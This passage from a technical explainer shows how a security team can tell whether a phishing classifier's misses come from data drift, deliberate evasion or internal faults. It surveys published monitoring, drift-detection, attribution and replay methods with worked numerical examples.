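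D3M can also fail no matter how many items it sees. If the highest disagreement rate is no greater on the new data than on the old, D3M is not much more likely to detect a loss than to raise a false alarm. This could easily happen with the picture invoices, because the versions differ only in the last layer. If the earlier layers ignore links in pictures, every version will pass the email without disagreement. Rare attacks also barely change the disagreement rate. Even if the versions disagreed about all 250 extra misses in the mail service, the rate over a day's mail would rise by only 0.025 percentage points. None of the experiments involved a security classifier or an attacker.

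Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses. A second model guesses the labels of a large batch of items, and the true labels on a small batch show how far the guesses mislead. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate ≈ (error rate on the large batch, by guessed labels) + (error rate on the small batch, by true labels) − (error rate on the small batch, by guessed labels)

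For example, guessed labels might imply an error rate of 10% on the large batch and 8% on the small one. If the true labels show 13% on the small batch, the guessed rate there is 5 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the large batch is 15%.

The method averages these estimates over time and calculates a cautious lower limit for the average. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the normal error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level the team sets in advance. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift and however good or bad the guesses are, but it requires some true labels in every round, on items drawn at random from current data. User reports would not meet this requirement, because users choose which emails to report.

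In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, prediction-powered monitoring received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method without any labels raised no alarm. In a second experiment, with a language model that answered questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with guessed labels and 530 without them. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many security teams would find too high.

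The delay comes partly from averaging over the whole past. Suppose a classifier works normally for 100 days and its error rate then jumps by twice the tolerance. The average takes another 100 days to exceed the tolerance, even if every label is available. Phishing is also much rarer than the errors in these experiments, so when the mail service's recall falls from 95% to 70%, its overall error rate rises only from about 0.105% to 0.130%.

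A team could reduce these problems with larger batches or by restarting the average at regular intervals, but the alarm still wouldn't identify a cause, because both detection methods output only a yes or a no. Zhang and colleagues knew what had gone wrong in their experiments because they had added the noise and the harder questions themselves. Their method measures errors, so it would respond the same way to a new phishing design, a successful trick or a broken picture reader. Nguyen and colleagues leave the next step to the user, suggesting options such as retraining or a deeper audit.

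### What breaks the argument

The three histories of the fake invoice are indistinguishable only while the investigator is limited to the logged inputs and scores. Four kinds of additional evidence can separate some of them:

- True labels show whether recall has fallen. They would tell the mail service whether it is missing 300 phishing emails a day or 37. They don't show why.
- A reference copy shows what an earlier, tested system would have done with the same email. If last month's copy reads the picture and scores the email at 0.90, the live system has probably developed a fault. If the copy also scores it at 0.77, a recent fault is unlikely, but the copy may share a defect that dates from training.
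- Input history, the record of the sender's earlier attempts, helps to separate evasion from drift.
- Active queries are test inputs that the investigator designs and submits. If moving the link from the picture into the text raises the score from 0.77 to 0.90, the picture made the difference. That result fits all three histories, but a query with a known right answer can go further. If the system is supposed to read links in pictures and fails on a simple test picture, it has a fault. Queries have limits too, since the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues can escape any feasible set of them.

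No single item on this list separates all three causes in every case. A reference copy can reveal a recent fault but not why a sender chose a picture, and a sender's history cannot show that the picture reader has stopped working. Even together, they may not identify the cause. If the criminals perfected the invoice against another company's filter, a reference copy may rule out a recent fault, but drift and evasion will still fit the evidence equally well.

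## What do internal representations and explanations add?

Logged inputs and scores leave out what the model computes in between. A neural network turns the features x into a score in several steps, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These numbers are the model's representation of the item. Two emails that both score 0.77 can have very different representations, because different numbers can combine to give the same score.

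A team can use diagnostic tools to check whether a missed email was unlike the training data and which of its features raised or lowered the classifier's score. Some of these tools examine the classifier's internals, while others build a separate model alongside it.

### CADE: distance from familiar items

In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe a drift detector that runs alongside a classifier and picks out items unlike the training data. They did not want to rely on the classifier's own probabilities, because these must add up to one over the known classes. If the only classes are phishing and harmless, an email that scores 0.02 for phishing must score 0.98 for harmless, even if it resembles neither class.

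CADE trains a separate neural network called an autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses an item's features into a much shorter list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the features from that list. Training keeps the rebuilding error small and also adds a penalty for pairs of training items. If d is the distance between the compressed versions of two items, the penalty is

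d² if they belong to the same class

max(0, m − d)² if they belong to different classes

The first penalty pulls items of the same class together. The second pushes items of different classes apart until the distance between them is at least m. CADE then scores a new item in five steps:

1. It compresses all the training items and averages those in each class i to find the centre of the class.
2. It measures how far each training item lies from the centre of its class and takes the median of these distances, M_i.
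3. It calculates how far each of those distances is from M_i. The median of these differences, times a fixed constant b, is the median absolute deviation, MAD_i, which is larger for a class that is more spread out.
4. It compresses the new item, measures its distance D_i from each centre, and calculates A_i = |D_i − M_i| / MAD_i.
5. It takes the smallest A_i as the item's score. If even that exceeds 3.5, the item is an outlier for every class and CADE reports it as drifting.

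Here is a small case with five training emails in each class and b = 1:

| | Harmless | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Distances of training emails from the centre | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Median distance | 2.0 | 3 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distance of the fake invoice from the centre | 5 | 10 |
| Score of the fake invoice | 6 | 7 |

The smaller score is 6, so CADE reports the invoice. An email 3.5 from the harmless centre would score 3 and count as familiar. Because the formula uses the absolute difference from the median, it has the side effect that CADE can also report emails unusually close to a centre. In this example, an email 0.1 from the harmless centre and 9 from the phishing centre scores 3.8, so CADE would report it.

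To test CADE, the researchers left each of eight Android malware families out of the training data in turn and ranked the test items from most to least unfamiliar. They then calculated how well an analyst working down the list would find the missing family. CADE's best F1 averaged 0.96 across the eight families, compared with 0.80 for an earlier detector called Transcend and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. On Windows malware from a security company, CADE trained on 10 families and scored 0.95 when tested on 160 new ones.

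These figures assume that the analyst stops at the best point in the list, which a real analyst can only guess. The malware tests also contained no harmless programs, because the classifier's task was to name the family. A classifier that only separates malicious from harmless items may still catch a new family, so an unfamiliar item is not necessarily a missed detection.

CADE can also suggest what makes an item unfamiliar. It searches for a small set of features that, when replaced with those of a typical training item, bring the item much closer to the nearest centre. For the fake invoice, CADE might identify the picture. That would explain why CADE reported the email, but the classifier may have passed it for some other reason.

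### Transcendent: rank among familiar items

Transcendent, the improved version of Transcend that *Transcending Transcend* presents, withholds verdicts that are likely to be wrong and quarantines the items until an expert has examined them. It judges a new item by its rank among the training items. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, set out the calculation. For each class i, the item gets a p-value:

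p_i = (training items in class i that are at least as unlike the rest of the class as the new item) / (all training items in class i)

Two further numbers follow from the p-values:

credibility = the p-value for the class that the classifier predicted

confidence = 1 − the highest p-value for any other class

The product of credibility and confidence is low if the item fits its predicted class badly or fits another class well. Suppose there are 100 training emails in each class, and that the classifier predicts "harmless" for three new emails:

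| Email | p, harmless | p, phishing | Credibility | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary newsletter | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Payment reminder that fits both classes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fake invoice with the link in a picture | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Only four of the 100 harmless training emails are as unusual as the fake invoice, so the classifier's prediction that it is harmless has low credibility. The prediction's confidence of 0.98 could easily mislead an investigator, because it means only that the email looks even less like phishing than like harmless mail.

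Transcendent sets a separate threshold for each class. A credibility threshold of 0.05 for harmless verdicts would quarantine the fake invoice, but by the definition of a p-value it would also quarantine about 5% of harmless mail that is just like the training data. In the invented mail service, that is about 50,000 messages a day, which is far too many for an alarm on all mail. The calculation is more practical for an investigator who already has a missed email and wants to know how unusual it was.

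The result also depends on how the team measures likeness. Yang, Lie and Papernot describe a version that uses the distance from the boundary between the classes, so an item far from it on the harmless side counts as a very typical harmless item even if no training item lies near it. With that measure, low credibility means the item is close to the boundary, which is a different kind of oddity from the one CADE measures.

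### A separate model next to the classifier

CADE's representation comes from its own autoencoder, which doesn't use the classifier's weights, so a faulty update to the classifier doesn't change CADE's scores. If a missed email's score shows that it closely resembles the training data, an investigator can treat novelty as a less likely explanation, and a fault in the classifier, a wrong training label or ordinary error as more likely.

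The separation is less useful when the feature extractor is broken, because CADE receives the same damaged features as the classifier. If the live code measures a website's age in the wrong unit, the features may look strange, and CADE may report drift even though the websites haven't changed. If the picture reader stops working and every picture looks blank, the fake invoice may resemble an ordinary email with a company logo, and CADE may report no drift.

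A separate model can also judge unfamiliarity by features that the classifier ignores, or overlook features that the classifier depends on. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of CADE. Its detector also contains an autoencoder, but one trained with feedback from the classifier. The autoencoder rebuilds each item, and the detector checks whether the classifier gives the original and the rebuilt version similar verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the detector has probably failed to capture something that matters to the classifier. On two malware collections and three classifiers, DREAM raised the AUC for detecting drift by an average of 11.5% to 13.6% over three earlier detectors, including CADE and Transcendent. Most of this work, like the tests of CADE, concerns new malware families, so it doesn't show how well DREAM would pick out missed attacks.

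### Does unfamiliarity separate drift from evasion?

An unfamiliar item could result from drift, evasion or a fault. Yang, Guo and colleagues list attackers' changes, ordinary changes in behaviour and unknown system bugs as possible causes of the drift that CADE reports. The detector from He and colleagues is not meant to distinguish obfuscation from drift, because they count obfuscation as a form of drift.

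A familiar item doesn't rule out evasion, because an attacker may deliberately imitate harmless mail. At best, unfamiliarity changes the odds. Suppose a detector of unfamiliar items flags 60% of misses caused by drift and 40% of those caused by evasion. By Bayes' rule, a flag then raises odds of three to one in favour of drift to only 4.5 to one. Nobody has measured such percentages for the mail service, and they would change whenever attackers changed their methods.

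Uncertainty is a related signal. A common measure is entropy, which for a score f is

H = −f · log₂ f − (1 − f) · log₂(1 − f)

Entropy is 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0 for a score of 0 or 1. The fake invoice's score of 0.77 gives an entropy of 0.78. A missed email with a score of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.14, so the classifier passed it with little apparent uncertainty.

*Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether uncertainty gives a warning under drift and under evasion. The study combined four neural networks for detecting Android malware with six ways of handling uncertainty, giving 24 detectors. One of the six left the network unchanged, another averaged the scores of ten copies trained from different random starting points, and a third drew the network's weights from probability distributions learned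 in training.

The researchers trained the detectors on apps from before 2013, then tested them on 12,383 malicious and 340 harmless apps from a different collection. The accuracy of one plain network fell from 99.3% on familiar data to 64.0% on the new apps. Its recall, calculated from the published figures, fell from 96% to about 63%. The plain networks' predictions had zero entropy for many of the new apps, so a large number of their mistakes came with no measured uncertainty. A version of the first network that drew its weights from probability distributions was 82.7% accurate on the new apps, and its uncertainty better indicated which predictions were wrong.

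Li and colleagues concluded that uncertainty helps to some extent when the data have changed, but that evasion can make it useless. The apps and networks they studied are now old. A confident miss is not enough to infer evasion, because the plain networks were also confident about apps that merely came from another collection.

Yang, Lie and Papernot found in tests from August 2026 that a drift detector can still flag malware that evades the classifier, and that CADE may flag an item that Transcendent does not. An investigator therefore can't treat a report from either detector as evidence against evasion.

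### Which features produced the score?

Feature attribution divides a model's score among the features of an item. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a group's gains fairly among its members.

Suppose a classifier uses only two features and gives emails an average score of 0.20. Emails with urgent wording score 0.30 on average, those with a new website score 0.40, and those with both features score 0.90. If we start from the average and add the urgent wording first, it contributes 0.10 and the website then contributes 0.60. In the other order, the website contributes 0.20 and the wording 0.50. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 0.30 for the wording and 0.40 for the website. These add up to 0.70, the difference between 0.90 and 0.20.

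With n features, the calculation averages over all possible orders. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the general formula, in which v(T) is the average score of items that share the features in the set T, minus the overall average:

S_j = Σ_T [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) )

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out feature j. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually relies on shortcuts or approximations.

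For a model that simply adds up the evidence, the calculation is easy. If feature j has the weight a_j and the average value μ_j, and the features are independent, its contribution is a_j · (x_j − μ_j). On the log-odds scale from the section on internal faults, the fake invoice might look like this:

| | Contribution to s |
|---|---|
| Average email | −3.0 |
| Urgent request for payment | +2.4 |
| Unknown sender | +1.6 |
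| Reply address that differs from the sender's | +1.2 |
| No link in the text | −1.0 |
| Total | 1.2 |

A total of 1.2 corresponds to a score of 0.77, just below the threshold score of 0.80, which corresponds to a total of 1.39. Without the last contribution, the total would be 2.2 and the score 0.90. The investigator therefore knows that the absence of a text link was enough to let the email pass.

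But the table has no row for the link in the picture. Attribution divides the score among the features the model receives, so it cannot include evidence that the feature extractor never collected. The table also doesn't show why the text had no link, so all three histories of this email remain possible.

### When the reasons change but the scores do not

A team can also monitor the distribution of attributions over time. Mougan and colleagues call a change in this distribution an explanation shift, and it can reveal a change that ordinary monitoring misses.

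Suppose a simple classifier flags an email if it combines urgent wording with a new website, or an attachment with an unknown sender. Here are 1,000 emails from each of two months:

| What the email contains | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording and a new website (flagged) | 100 | 0 |
| Urgent wording only | 0 | 100 |
| New website only | 0 | 100 |
| Attachment and an unknown sender (flagged) | 0 | 100 |
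| Attachment only | 100 | 0 |
| Unknown sender only | 100 | 0 |
| None of these | 700 | 700 |

Each of the four features occurs in 100 emails in both months, and the classifier flags 100 emails in both. A team that monitors the scores and each feature separately would see no change. But the attributions would show that the flagged emails' scores came from wording and websites in January, and from attachments and senders in June.

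To detect such changes, Mougan and colleagues calculate the attributions for a set of familiar items and a set of new ones, then train a second model to predict from an item's attributions which set it belongs to. If the second model's AUC is about 0.5, it does no better than chance, and the classifier is using its features in much the same way as before. If the AUC is clearly higher, the second model's weights show which attributions have changed most.

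In one experiment, two features kept the same individual distributions, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 items from each period, a standard test of each feature separately found no significant difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary monitoring, because a simple check of the correlation would also have found the change. The target was the product of the two features, so the average score should also have risen, from about 0 to about 0.2.

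In another example, the scores stayed the same while the attributions changed, but each feature's distribution had also visibly changed. So the published examples show that attributions can reveal more than scores alone, or more than single features alone. The invented emails above show that monitoring scores and monitoring single features can both fail at once, although checking pairs of features would also have been enough in that case.

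Monitoring attributions avoids false alarms about irrelevant changes, because a feature that never affects the score always has a Shapley value of zero. For missed detections, this is also a weakness. If the classifier does not use pictures, criminals can move all their links into pictures and the attribution for pictures will stay at zero. The attributions for other features, such as text links, may change, but only if the model uses those features.

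Like other alarms that work without labels, an explanation shift doesn't identify a cause. Mougan and colleagues describe their method's results as hints for an engineer.

### X-MAP: explanations of missed spam

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, applied attribution directly to the mistakes of spam and phishing classifiers. They expected the reasons for a wrong verdict to look different from the usual reasons for a correct one. X-MAP, which they presented in February 2026, works in four stages:

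1. It trains a text classifier on 10,000 features for words and phrases and 17 for structure, such as the number of digits.
2. It calculates the Shapley values for each message and separates the contributions towards "spam" from those towards "legitimate".
3. It groups the 200 most important features on each side into ten topics. From messages that the classifier judged correctly, it works out how much each topic usually contributes to a correct flag or a correct pass.
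4. It compares a new message's topics with the usual profile for its verdict. A large difference suggests that the verdict is wrong.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a message's topic shares q and a usual profile p, with the midpoint h = (p + q) / 2, it is

JS = ½ · Σ p · ln(p / h) + ½ · Σ q · ln(q / h)

Suppose three topics usually contribute 70%, 20% and 10% to a correct pass. A message with shares of 60%, 25% and 15% has a divergence of about 0.006. One with shares of 20%, 20% and 60% has a divergence of about 0.17, so its pass is worth checking again.

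The researchers tested X-MAP on text messages and on a collection of phishing and ordinary emails, and used a language model to write additional messages for the smaller class. On the text messages, missed spam differed more from the usual profile for a pass than legitimate messages did:

| Classifier | Average divergence, correct passes | Average divergence, missed spam | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
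| Logistic regression | 0.054 | 0.121 | 2.2 |
| Support vector machine | 0.106 | 0.192 | 1.8 |

According to the abstract, wrongly classified messages diverge at least twice as much as correctly classified ones, but this is not quite true of the second row. The groups also overlap. For logistic regression, the averages differ by 0.067, while the standard deviation within each group is about 0.052.

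X-MAP worked best on false alarms. Among messages that logistic regression had flagged, one version reached an AUC of 0.98 for telling false alarms from real spam. At a setting that caught 95% of the false alarms, it mislabeled only 9% of the correct flags as false alarms. Among messages that the classifier had passed, simpler measures of its uncertainty tended to do better. The researchers suggest that many missed messages contain no strong, coherent signs of spam, which would leave an attribution method little evidence to use.

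They also used X-MAP as a second check. An uncertainty measure first set aside doubtful verdicts, with its threshold set to catch 95% of the mistakes. X-MAP then restored the verdicts whose topics looked normal. With logistic regression, it restored 94% of the correct verdicts that the first check had set aside, but also 15% of the wrong ones. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats words as independent, it restored nearly 98% of the correct verdicts, the highest rate, but also 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers calculate a net benefit by subtracting the restored mistakes from the restored correct verdicts. A security team would probably weight the two differently, since letting through one more phishing email can do far more harm than reviewing one more newsletter.

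An investigator could still use X-MAP's topic profiles to interpret a missed detection. The profiles might show, for example, that business vocabulary contributed far more than usual to the benign classification. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the profiles differ between drift, evasion and model faults.

### Sparse autoencoders

Words are a convenient unit for attribution in simple text classifiers. In a large neural network, however, a word's meaning depends on its context, and a single number in the representation may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these by expanding the classifier's own representation into a much longer list of numbers, of which only a few may be active at once. Ideally, each number in the longer list stands for one concept that a person can recognise. CADE's autoencoder, by contrast, compresses an item.

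*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, Capital One and Northeastern University, September 2026) presents a tool for examining a classifier's errors in this way. Its example is a language model that sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 768 numbers. The sparse autoencoder expands these into 6,144 learned features, of which only eight are active for any token. One feature responds to sports statistics and another to mentions of hostages.

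The model has too many features (6,144) to inspect by hand, so the tool ranks them by their connection with errors. For each feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and compares the model's predictions with the true labels. A user can, for instance, find the features with the highest share of technology articles that the model classified as business. A phishing team could similarly rank features by the share of emails that are phishing but that the classifier passed. If a feature for formal business language ranked high, that would support the suspicion that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

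The ranking would need adjustment for rare attacks. In the invented mail service, 50 of 1,000,000 messages are misses, or 0.005%. A feature active in 10,000 messages, 20 of them misses, has a miss rate of 0.2%, which is forty times the average and worth investigating. A feature active in two messages, one of them a miss, has a miss rate of 50% and would rank far above it, probably by chance. The ranking also needs true labels, so it can find patterns only among misses that the team already knows about.

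Five doctoral students each spent half an hour using the tool on the news classifier. They generally liked it, but found some features hard to interpret. For features with high error rates, they sometimes could not tell from the short excerpts whether the model or the label was wrong. A feature's name can also be misleading, as with one feature that responded most strongly to text about nuclear weapons but also responded, more weakly, to text about international conflict in general.

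Kerrigan and colleagues note that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A feature may be active in many misses without affecting the score. To test for an effect, a team would have to change the feature's value inside the model and see whether the score changes. The study did not involve phishing, malware or any deliberate evasion, so its results do not show how much sparse autoencoders would help with missed attacks.

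### Missing evidence, outweighed evidence and altered computation

For a particular miss, these tools can help distinguish three findings that look the same in the log. Suppose the team first makes a copy of the fake invoice with the link removed from the picture and runs both versions through the live system. If the features and every layer of the representation are identical, the link never reached the model, so the model could not have used it, whatever its weights or threshold. The cause could then lie in the feature extractor or the scanner. The extractor may never have been able to read pictures, or it may have stopped working on Monday. With a cloaked website, the scanner may have received a harmless page.

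If the two versions differ in the extracted features but not in the last layer, the model received the evidence but lost it before computing the score. This may be because the model could classify its training data without using picture links.

Evidence of an attack can also reach the last layer but be outweighed by other evidence. In the attribution table, the urgent request, unknown sender and odd reply address together added 5.2, but the starting value and the lack of a text link kept the total just below the threshold. The newsletter that the Gemma model passed because of its professional vocabulary is a similar case. Outweighed evidence is consistent with drift, if new attacks happen to contain more harmless-looking material, and with evasion, if somebody added that material on purpose, but it also occurs in ordinary error. A sparse autoencoder feature that responds to the picture link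 does not show that the evidence was outweighed, because information can be present in a representation without influencing the score.

The third finding requires a reference copy. The team runs the same raw email through the live system and the reference copy and compares the numbers at each stage. If the features and the first layer match, but one number in the second layer is 0.41 in the reference copy and 0.02 in the live system, something has changed between the two layers, most likely a weight. This is much stronger evidence of an internal fault than an unusual score, although the team still has to check that nobody made the change on purpose. Tiny differences may only be due to different hardware rounding the results differently.

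This comparison works only if the two copies are supposed to have the same weights. Retraining can rearrange a network's internal numbers without changing what it does. If the first two units in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, every score stays the same, but comparing the layer's first number with its old value would seem to show a serious fault. After retraining, a team can compare the scores, or check whether emails that were close together in the old representation are still close together in the new one.

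Even an exact match between the two copies doesn't rule out an error that affects both. They may share a defect from training, and if both take a website's reputation from the same feed and it has stopped working, they will use the same wrong number.

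## Which controlled tests separate the causes?

A controlled test changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. For a missed email, an investigator can change the system's version, the data it receives or the content of the email, and see which change makes the system detect the email.

### Replay from raw emails

Replay means running archived inputs again through a chosen version of the system. The archive has to contain the raw emails, because stored features can't reveal a fault in the code that produced them. For the fake invoice, a replay has three steps:

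1. Run the raw email through a copy of the deployed version and check whether the features and score match the log.
2. Recompute the features with the reference copy's extractor and compare them with the logged ones.
3. Run the email through the rest of the reference copy and compare the scores and verdicts.

Before trusting any difference between versions, the team should run some emails through the same version twice. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends this check because a model compared with itself should show little or no difference. If the invoice scores 0.77 on one run and 0.82 on the next, a gap of that size between two versions is not evidence that they behave differently.

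Each kind of mismatch points to a different part of the system:

| Result of the replay | Probable location of the fault |
|---|---|
| The deployed extractor reproduces the logged features, but the reference extractor does not | The deployed extractor's code or settings |
| Neither extractor reproduces the logged features | A data feed or supporting program that failed at the time |
| Both versions extract the same features but give different scores | The deployed weights |
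| Both versions give the same score but different verdicts | The threshold |
| The deployed version extracts the logged features but gives a different score from the logged one | The running copy, for example if its weights changed in memory |
| Everything matches | No recent fault in the parts that the team replayed |

Suppose the program that reads links in pictures crashed on Monday. The program works on the test machine, so both versions find the link in the fake invoice and give the invoice a score of 0.90. But the logged score is 0.77, with no link found. So the fault was in the running service, not the code. A team that compared only the two versions would have found no difference.

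With many items, the pattern of mismatches gives further clues. Felipe Almeida describes how Nubank, a digital bank, matches recomputed features to logged ones by item number and plots the share of exact matches for each feature and day. He interprets the common patterns as follows:

- If a feature is missing from every live item, the training data may have used information that does not exist yet when the model has to decide. If it is missing from only some, the cause may be errors or timeouts.
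- If live values are consistently too high, the live code probably counts too much. If they are too low, it may count too little, such as transfers since midnight instead of in the last 24 hours.
- If the match rate drops suddenly and stays low, another team has probably changed a service that supplies the feature.
- If an item appears only in the live log, the system may be scoring items it was never meant for.

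Almeida also advises ignoring differences in the last few decimal places, since programming languages round numbers differently. The method dates back to at least 2019, when the survey *Machine Learning Testing* described how Breck matched features item by item to find differences between training and live data.

### Replay without hindsight

A replay can go wrong if it uses information that arrived after the attack. For example, a reputation database may list the fake invoice's website as malicious three days later. If the replay uses that entry, the reference copy might score the email at 0.99, and the team would suspect a fault in the live system even though nobody knew about the website when the email arrived.

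Filtering the database by date does not fully solve this, because records can arrive late and out of order. *USDB* (2026) describes this problem in a storage system for recommendations at ByteDance. Similarly, a warning dated 8:50 may not reach the mail filter until 9:20, too late for an email scored at 9:00. The system therefore has to record which entries were available to the model when it scored each email.

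Even a correct lookup of what the database contained at 9:00 may not return the value the classifier used. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) notes that live values can be stale even when the lookup is correct and the training and live systems share their code. Google advises logging the features when the model uses them. Hourly or daily copies of a slowly changing table give reasonably close values but don't remove the problem completely.

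If the team has logged the outside values, it can replay the email once with those values and once with the values a working feed would have supplied. The difference between the two runs shows how much the feed contributed to the miss.

### Two versions and two sets of data

Replaying one email can find a fault, but it can't show how much of a fall in recall the fault explains. For that, the team needs two sets of labelled phishing emails, one from before the trouble and one from the incident period, and runs both versions on both sets. Suppose the recalls are:

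| | Old phishing | Phishing from the incident period |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 95% | 90% |
| Deployed version | 80% | 70% |

Recall has fallen by 25 points, from 95% with the old system and old data to 70% with the new system and new data. How much of this is due to the system depends on which change comes first:

| Order of changes | Loss from the system change | Loss from the data change |
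|---|---|---|
| System, then data | 95 − 80 = 15 | 80 − 70 = 10 |
| Data, then system | 90 − 70 = 20 | 95 − 90 = 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 7.5 |

The averages are Shapley values, calculated for the two changes instead of the features of one email. They attribute 17.5 points to the system change and 7.5 to the data change, which may include both drift and evasion.

The system change causes a 15-point drop on the old emails and a 20-point drop on the new ones, so the two changes interact. Their combined drop is five points larger than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation assigns half of those five points to each change.

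An interaction like this can easily arise. Suppose the share of phishing emails with their link in a picture has risen from 10% to 35%. The reference copy catches 97% of phishing with text links and 77% of phishing with picture links. After a faulty update, the deployed version catches 84% and 44%. These figures produce the four recalls above. The update lowers recall more for emails with picture links, so the overall loss of recall from the update grew as those emails became more common.

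The Shapley split is a fair summary of the past, but it does not predict how much a repair will help. If the team reverts to the reference copy today, recall rises from 70% to 90%, a gain of 20 points rather than 17.5.

The team should exclude any email that either version was trained on, because it could make that version's measured recall too high. The team should also run harmless mail through both versions to measure false alarms. A deliberately raised threshold lowers recall but also reduces false alarms, and a test on phishing emails alone would show only the lower recall.

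### How many emails the test needs

With few emails, chance can hide the smaller effects. The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error, assuming that the emails are independent and that the reference copy catches everything the deployed version catches.

| | Estimate | Margin with 100 emails in each set | Margin with 1,000 emails in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| System change | 17.5 | ± 5.3 | ± 1.7 |
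| Data change | 7.5 | ± 8.4 | ± 2.6 |
| Interaction | 5 | ± 10.5 | ± 3.3 |

With 100 emails in each set, the team can be confident that the system change harmed detection, but not that the data change did. The estimate of the system change's effect is more precise because both versions classify the same emails, so an unusually hard set affects both. Near copies from one campaign provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated emails.

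Labeling takes the most effort. For spam filters, Google suggests letting a small random share of mail through unfiltered, and considers 10,000 examples enough to measure performance quite accurately. In the invented mail service, 10,000 random messages contain only about ten phishing emails, and few companies would want to deliver those on purpose. Reviewers can instead read a larger share of the suspicious-looking messages and correct for this by weighting each message by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a message with a 30% chance counts as 10/3 messages. Low-scoring messages still need some chance of selection, or the sample will leave out the misses that the classifier was most confident about.

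Using the emails that users reported as the incident set distorts the result. The deployed version missed all of them, so its recall on that set is necessarily 0%. If the reports are a random sample of the misses in the example, the reference copy catches two-thirds of them. The Shapley split then attributes about 41 points to the system and 54 to the data, which makes the data seem the larger cause when they are the smaller one.

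Adding the phishing that the filter caught creates the opposite problem, because it hides most of the fall in recall. The deployed version catches 700 of 1,000 phishing emails. If users report 22% of the 300 it misses, the set contains 700 caught emails and 66 missed ones, so recall appears to be 91% instead of 70%.

### Without labels for the new data

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to estimate current performance when the new items have no labels yet. They reproduce both the data fault and the population change on old, labelled items. To imitate the fault, they damage the old features, for instance by removing a value from 60% of items and filling the gap as the live system does. To imitate the population change, they give more weight to the kinds of items that have become more common, judging by features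 that the fault did not affect. They then run the model and compare its predictions with the old labels.

The paper's main example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, or because a failed database lookup fills their activity with zeros. In simulations where customers listened less, a standard method that only reweights the old customer data estimated F1 with an error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming that F1 had not changed. In simulations where the lookup failed, the standard method's error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

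Reproducing both changes generally gave better estimates than reproducing one, and it helped to rank repairs. In one week of the simulation, a failed lookup affected many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. In another week, correcting a currency error would have gained by far the most, but a test that ignored the change in customers gave a slightly negative estimate.

Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and, in most tests, assumed the team had already identified them. Their estimate missed a sharp deterioration in a week when the share of departing customers nearly doubled. The method assumes that items with the same unaffected features still have the same mix of labels and remaining features as before. A new kind of phishing that looks like harmless mail breaks this assumption, so a mail service still needs some current labels.

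### Dividing the effect of the data

In the two-by-two test, the reference copy's recall falls from 95% to 90% even though the system hasn't changed. Investigators can examine such a loss more closely with two methods, both of which use one fixed model and labelled items from two datasets.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE, a method for checking whether a model does worse because familiar but difficult items have become more common, because the same features now go with different labels, or because new kinds of items have appeared.

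To separate these, DISDE constructs a shared distribution S of items that are common in both the old data P and the new data Q:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

It does this by training a second classifier to tell old items from new ones. Items that this classifier cannot place with confidence get the most weight. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's error rates on items with features x in the old and new data, the total change in error is

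( E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] ) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + ( E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] )

where E_S, for example, is the average over the shared distribution. Here is a small invented case with a balanced mix of phishing and harmless emails:

| Kind of email | Share of old data | Share of new data | Share of S | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link in the text | 75% | 25% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
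| Link in a picture | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| QR code | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 40% |

The average error rate is 5% on the old data and 30% on the new data. On S, the average is 8% with the old error rates and 16% with the new ones. DISDE therefore attributes 3 points of the 25-point rise to a larger share of difficult emails (5% to 8%), 8 points to a changed relation between features and labels (8% to 16%), and 14 points to the new QR codes (16% to 30%).

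The team must include harmless mail in this analysis. If every item is phishing, the label never varies, so the middle term is always zero.

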